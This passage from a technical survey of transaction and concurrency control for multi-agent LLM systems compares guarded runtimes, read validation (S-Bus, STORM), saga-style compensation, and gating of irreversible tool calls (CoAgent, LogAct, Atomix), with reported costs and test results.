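Khan also compared guarded and unguarded agents on the three small workloads described in the previous section and found much lower costs. One guarded runtime gave each operation a fixed snapshot of the data and checked for conflicts when it wrote. This added about 8% to the tokens on one workload, but Khan could not distinguish any increase on the others from chance. Locks clearly raised the cost only in the triage pipeline, to 1.6 times the unguarded level with GPT-4o and 2.2 to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

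Conflicts were rarer in some of these workloads, and each one also cost less. In a further test, Khan varied how many agents competed for the same data and found that

extra tokens ≈ 108% × abort rate

Agents used about 10% more tokens at an abort rate of 0.09, and the formula gives about twice as many at 0.93. Each abort made an agent repeat roughly one model generation. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, almost every run had an abort, which discarded all of an agent's work on its task so far, including its model calls and tool calls.

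Khan's runtimes also often dropped a blocked operation instead of repeating it. In the edit-review workload, both runtimes discarded the reviewer's write in every session. The cost stayed close to that of an unguarded run partly because neither runtime repeated the review, which left the document without a valid one. A fair comparison would include the cost of completing the dropped work.

Khan's snapshot runtime also missed 3% of the triage sessions. In these, the triager read an old version of a ticket and passed on its decision without writing to the shared memory. The runtime checked only operations that wrote something, so the stale decision got through. Kung and Robinson's rule that a returned result counts as a write would have caught it.

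### Checking what an agent has read

Two other systems apply a version of optimistic validation each time an agent writes, instead of once at the end of its task. *S-Bus* sits between the agents and their shared documents and records every document an agent requests over HTTP. If any of those documents has changed by the time the agent writes, S-Bus rejects the write, and the agent has to read again. In the Django example, where one agent changes a database description that others have already read, S-Bus would reject the migration script, and the agent writing it would write a new script for the right database.

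In 80 runs of a planning task, 590 of 639 writes depended on an outdated view when S-Bus's check was off, and none of 638 did when it was on. But the check covers only what S-Bus can detect, and a single step's log misses about three quarters of what the agents refer to.

Preventing overwrites also doesn't make the agents' work fit together. When several agents wrote into one shared document, a language-model judge found contradictions in every final text with the check on and in 85.6% with it off. Without the check, agents overwrote some of the contradictory passages. When each agent had its own document, the results were coherent whether or not the agents had read outdated text.

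*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes STORM, a similar system for code. All agents work in one copy of the code. When an agent tries to write a file, STORM rejects the write if anyone has changed that file, or any other file the agent has read, since the agent read it. STORM then sends the agent the file's current content, the changes to it and a list of the other files that have changed since the agent read them. It also briefly reserves the file for the agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's writes.

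Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python libraries whose code the agents had to fill in. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests, compared with 63.8% for agents in separate working copies and 66.4% for a single agent. STORM cost about $290, separate copies about $210 and the single agent about $66. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM's average was higher than that of separate copies but slightly lower than the single agent's. STORM passed more tests in total with all three models because it did better on the largest libraries.

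Checking each write separately doesn't make whole tasks serializable. In the canary case, the release agent created the canary before anything it had read changed, so its write would pass the check. The repair agent would then restore three services whose settings nobody else had touched, so those writes would pass too, unless the system also counted the list of services as something the agent had read. Eswaran and colleagues' condition-based locks address this problem. Even then, a rejected write would only make the repair agent look again, and the agent would still have to decide that the canary was its concern.

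### Undoing work that others have seen

CoAgent's inverses build on an older method for long tasks. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones that other transactions can interleave with. If a later step fails, the database runs a *compensating* transaction for each completed step. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied this to language-model agents by pairing each step T₁, T₂, … with a compensating step C₁, C₂, …. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order. For example, if a flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel it had already booked.

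Compensation undoes one agent's unfinished work, but other agents may already have acted on it. Suppose A spends 60 of the budget of 100, and B finds only 40 left and doesn't buy its item. A later step of A's then fails, and its compensating step returns the 60. The balance is back to 100, but neither agent has its item. Running the agents one at a time could not give this result, because B would have bought its item either before A started or after A's refund.

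Chang and Geng describe SagaLLM as relaxing isolation, but they also require concurrent workflows to end in the same state as if they had run in some sequential order. Compensation alone doesn't meet that requirement, as the budget example shows. Lyu and colleagues also note that SagaLLM has no mechanism for making several agents serializable and no proof that they are.

Compensating steps can do damage if they restore old values. Suppose skill A spends 60 from a balance of 100, and another skill then spends 30, leaving 10. If A's inverse is "set the balance back to 100", it erases the other skill's spending. "Add 60" would be safe. CoAgent allows inverses that restore old values, but it first reverses every change that comes later in the object's rank order.

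A runtime can also cancel work that depended on a cancelled step. Khan built one that records which operations read the results of others. In the planner and executor test, it cancelled the executor's result every time a supervisor retracted the plan. This works if the executor's work exists only in shared memory, but the runtime can't recall an email that the executor has already sent.

### Actions that cannot be undone

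Emails and some payments cannot be undone, so a system has to delay them until they are sure to be correct. In CoAgent, whoever registers a tool marks it if its effects are irreversible. CoAgent refuses an agent's call to a marked tool until every lower-ranked agent has committed, then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. Agents that send many emails would therefore spend much of their time running one after another.

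Inverses also need preparation. Nobody can restore a deleted database without a copy, so CoAgent's tools save whatever the inverse will need before making a change. In *LogAct*, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) point out that agents often run code they have just written, for which nobody has defined an inverse. Their system records each intended action before the agent carries it out. After a crash, a model reads the record, examines the environment and works out how to finish or reverse the action. *LogAct* says this can't guarantee a clean result.

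Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, handle irreversible actions at the point where an agent calls a tool. Atomix groups the calls that must succeed or fail together into a transaction, and treats their effects differently:

- Reversible changes, such as a refundable booking, happen at once, and Atomix compensates for them if the transaction fails.
- Changes that can wait, such as edits to local files, happen when the transaction commits.
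- Irreversible actions, such as emails, wait at a gate until the transaction commits, and meanwhile the agent receives a message that the action is in a queue.

A transaction can commit only after the surrounding software has *sealed* it, meaning the transaction will make no more calls. The software must also confirm that, for each object the transaction used, all earlier transactions on that object have finished. If one of them changed something the transaction read, the transaction has to start again.

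Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which an agent tried to send an email and its transaction then failed. Atomix sent none of these emails, while compensation alone let 400 through, because sending an email can't be undone. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails from transactions that succeeded. When the developers deliberately labelled the email tool as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. The protection therefore depends on every tool being classified correctly and every call passing through Atomix.

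Atomix also prevented conflicts in tests where four agents tried to change the same customer orders, with no rule violations in 100 runs. Unguarded agents broke a rule about five times per run, and locking each call separately barely helped, because the agents still planned with outdated information between reading and writing. Lyu and colleagues object that Atomix has no proof that whole agents are serializable and doesn't track what an agent remembers from earlier transactions.

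Delaying an action until the transaction commits works only if the agent can continue without the action's result. If the agent needs a payment's confirmation number for its next step, it won't get the number until the commit, when it's too late to add steps to the transaction. The developer has to split the task into two transactions, and if the second fails, the payment has already gone through.

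Several irreversible actions in one transaction cause a similar problem. If Atomix releases two emails and the mail server rejects the second, Atomix can't withdraw the first. Mohammadi and colleagues say that only the services could prevent this, by supporting a protocol in which each guarantees it will complete its action before any of them acts. Most email servers and web services don't support such a protocol, so Atomix records which actions succeeded and which failed, and leaves a person to deal with the partly completed transaction.
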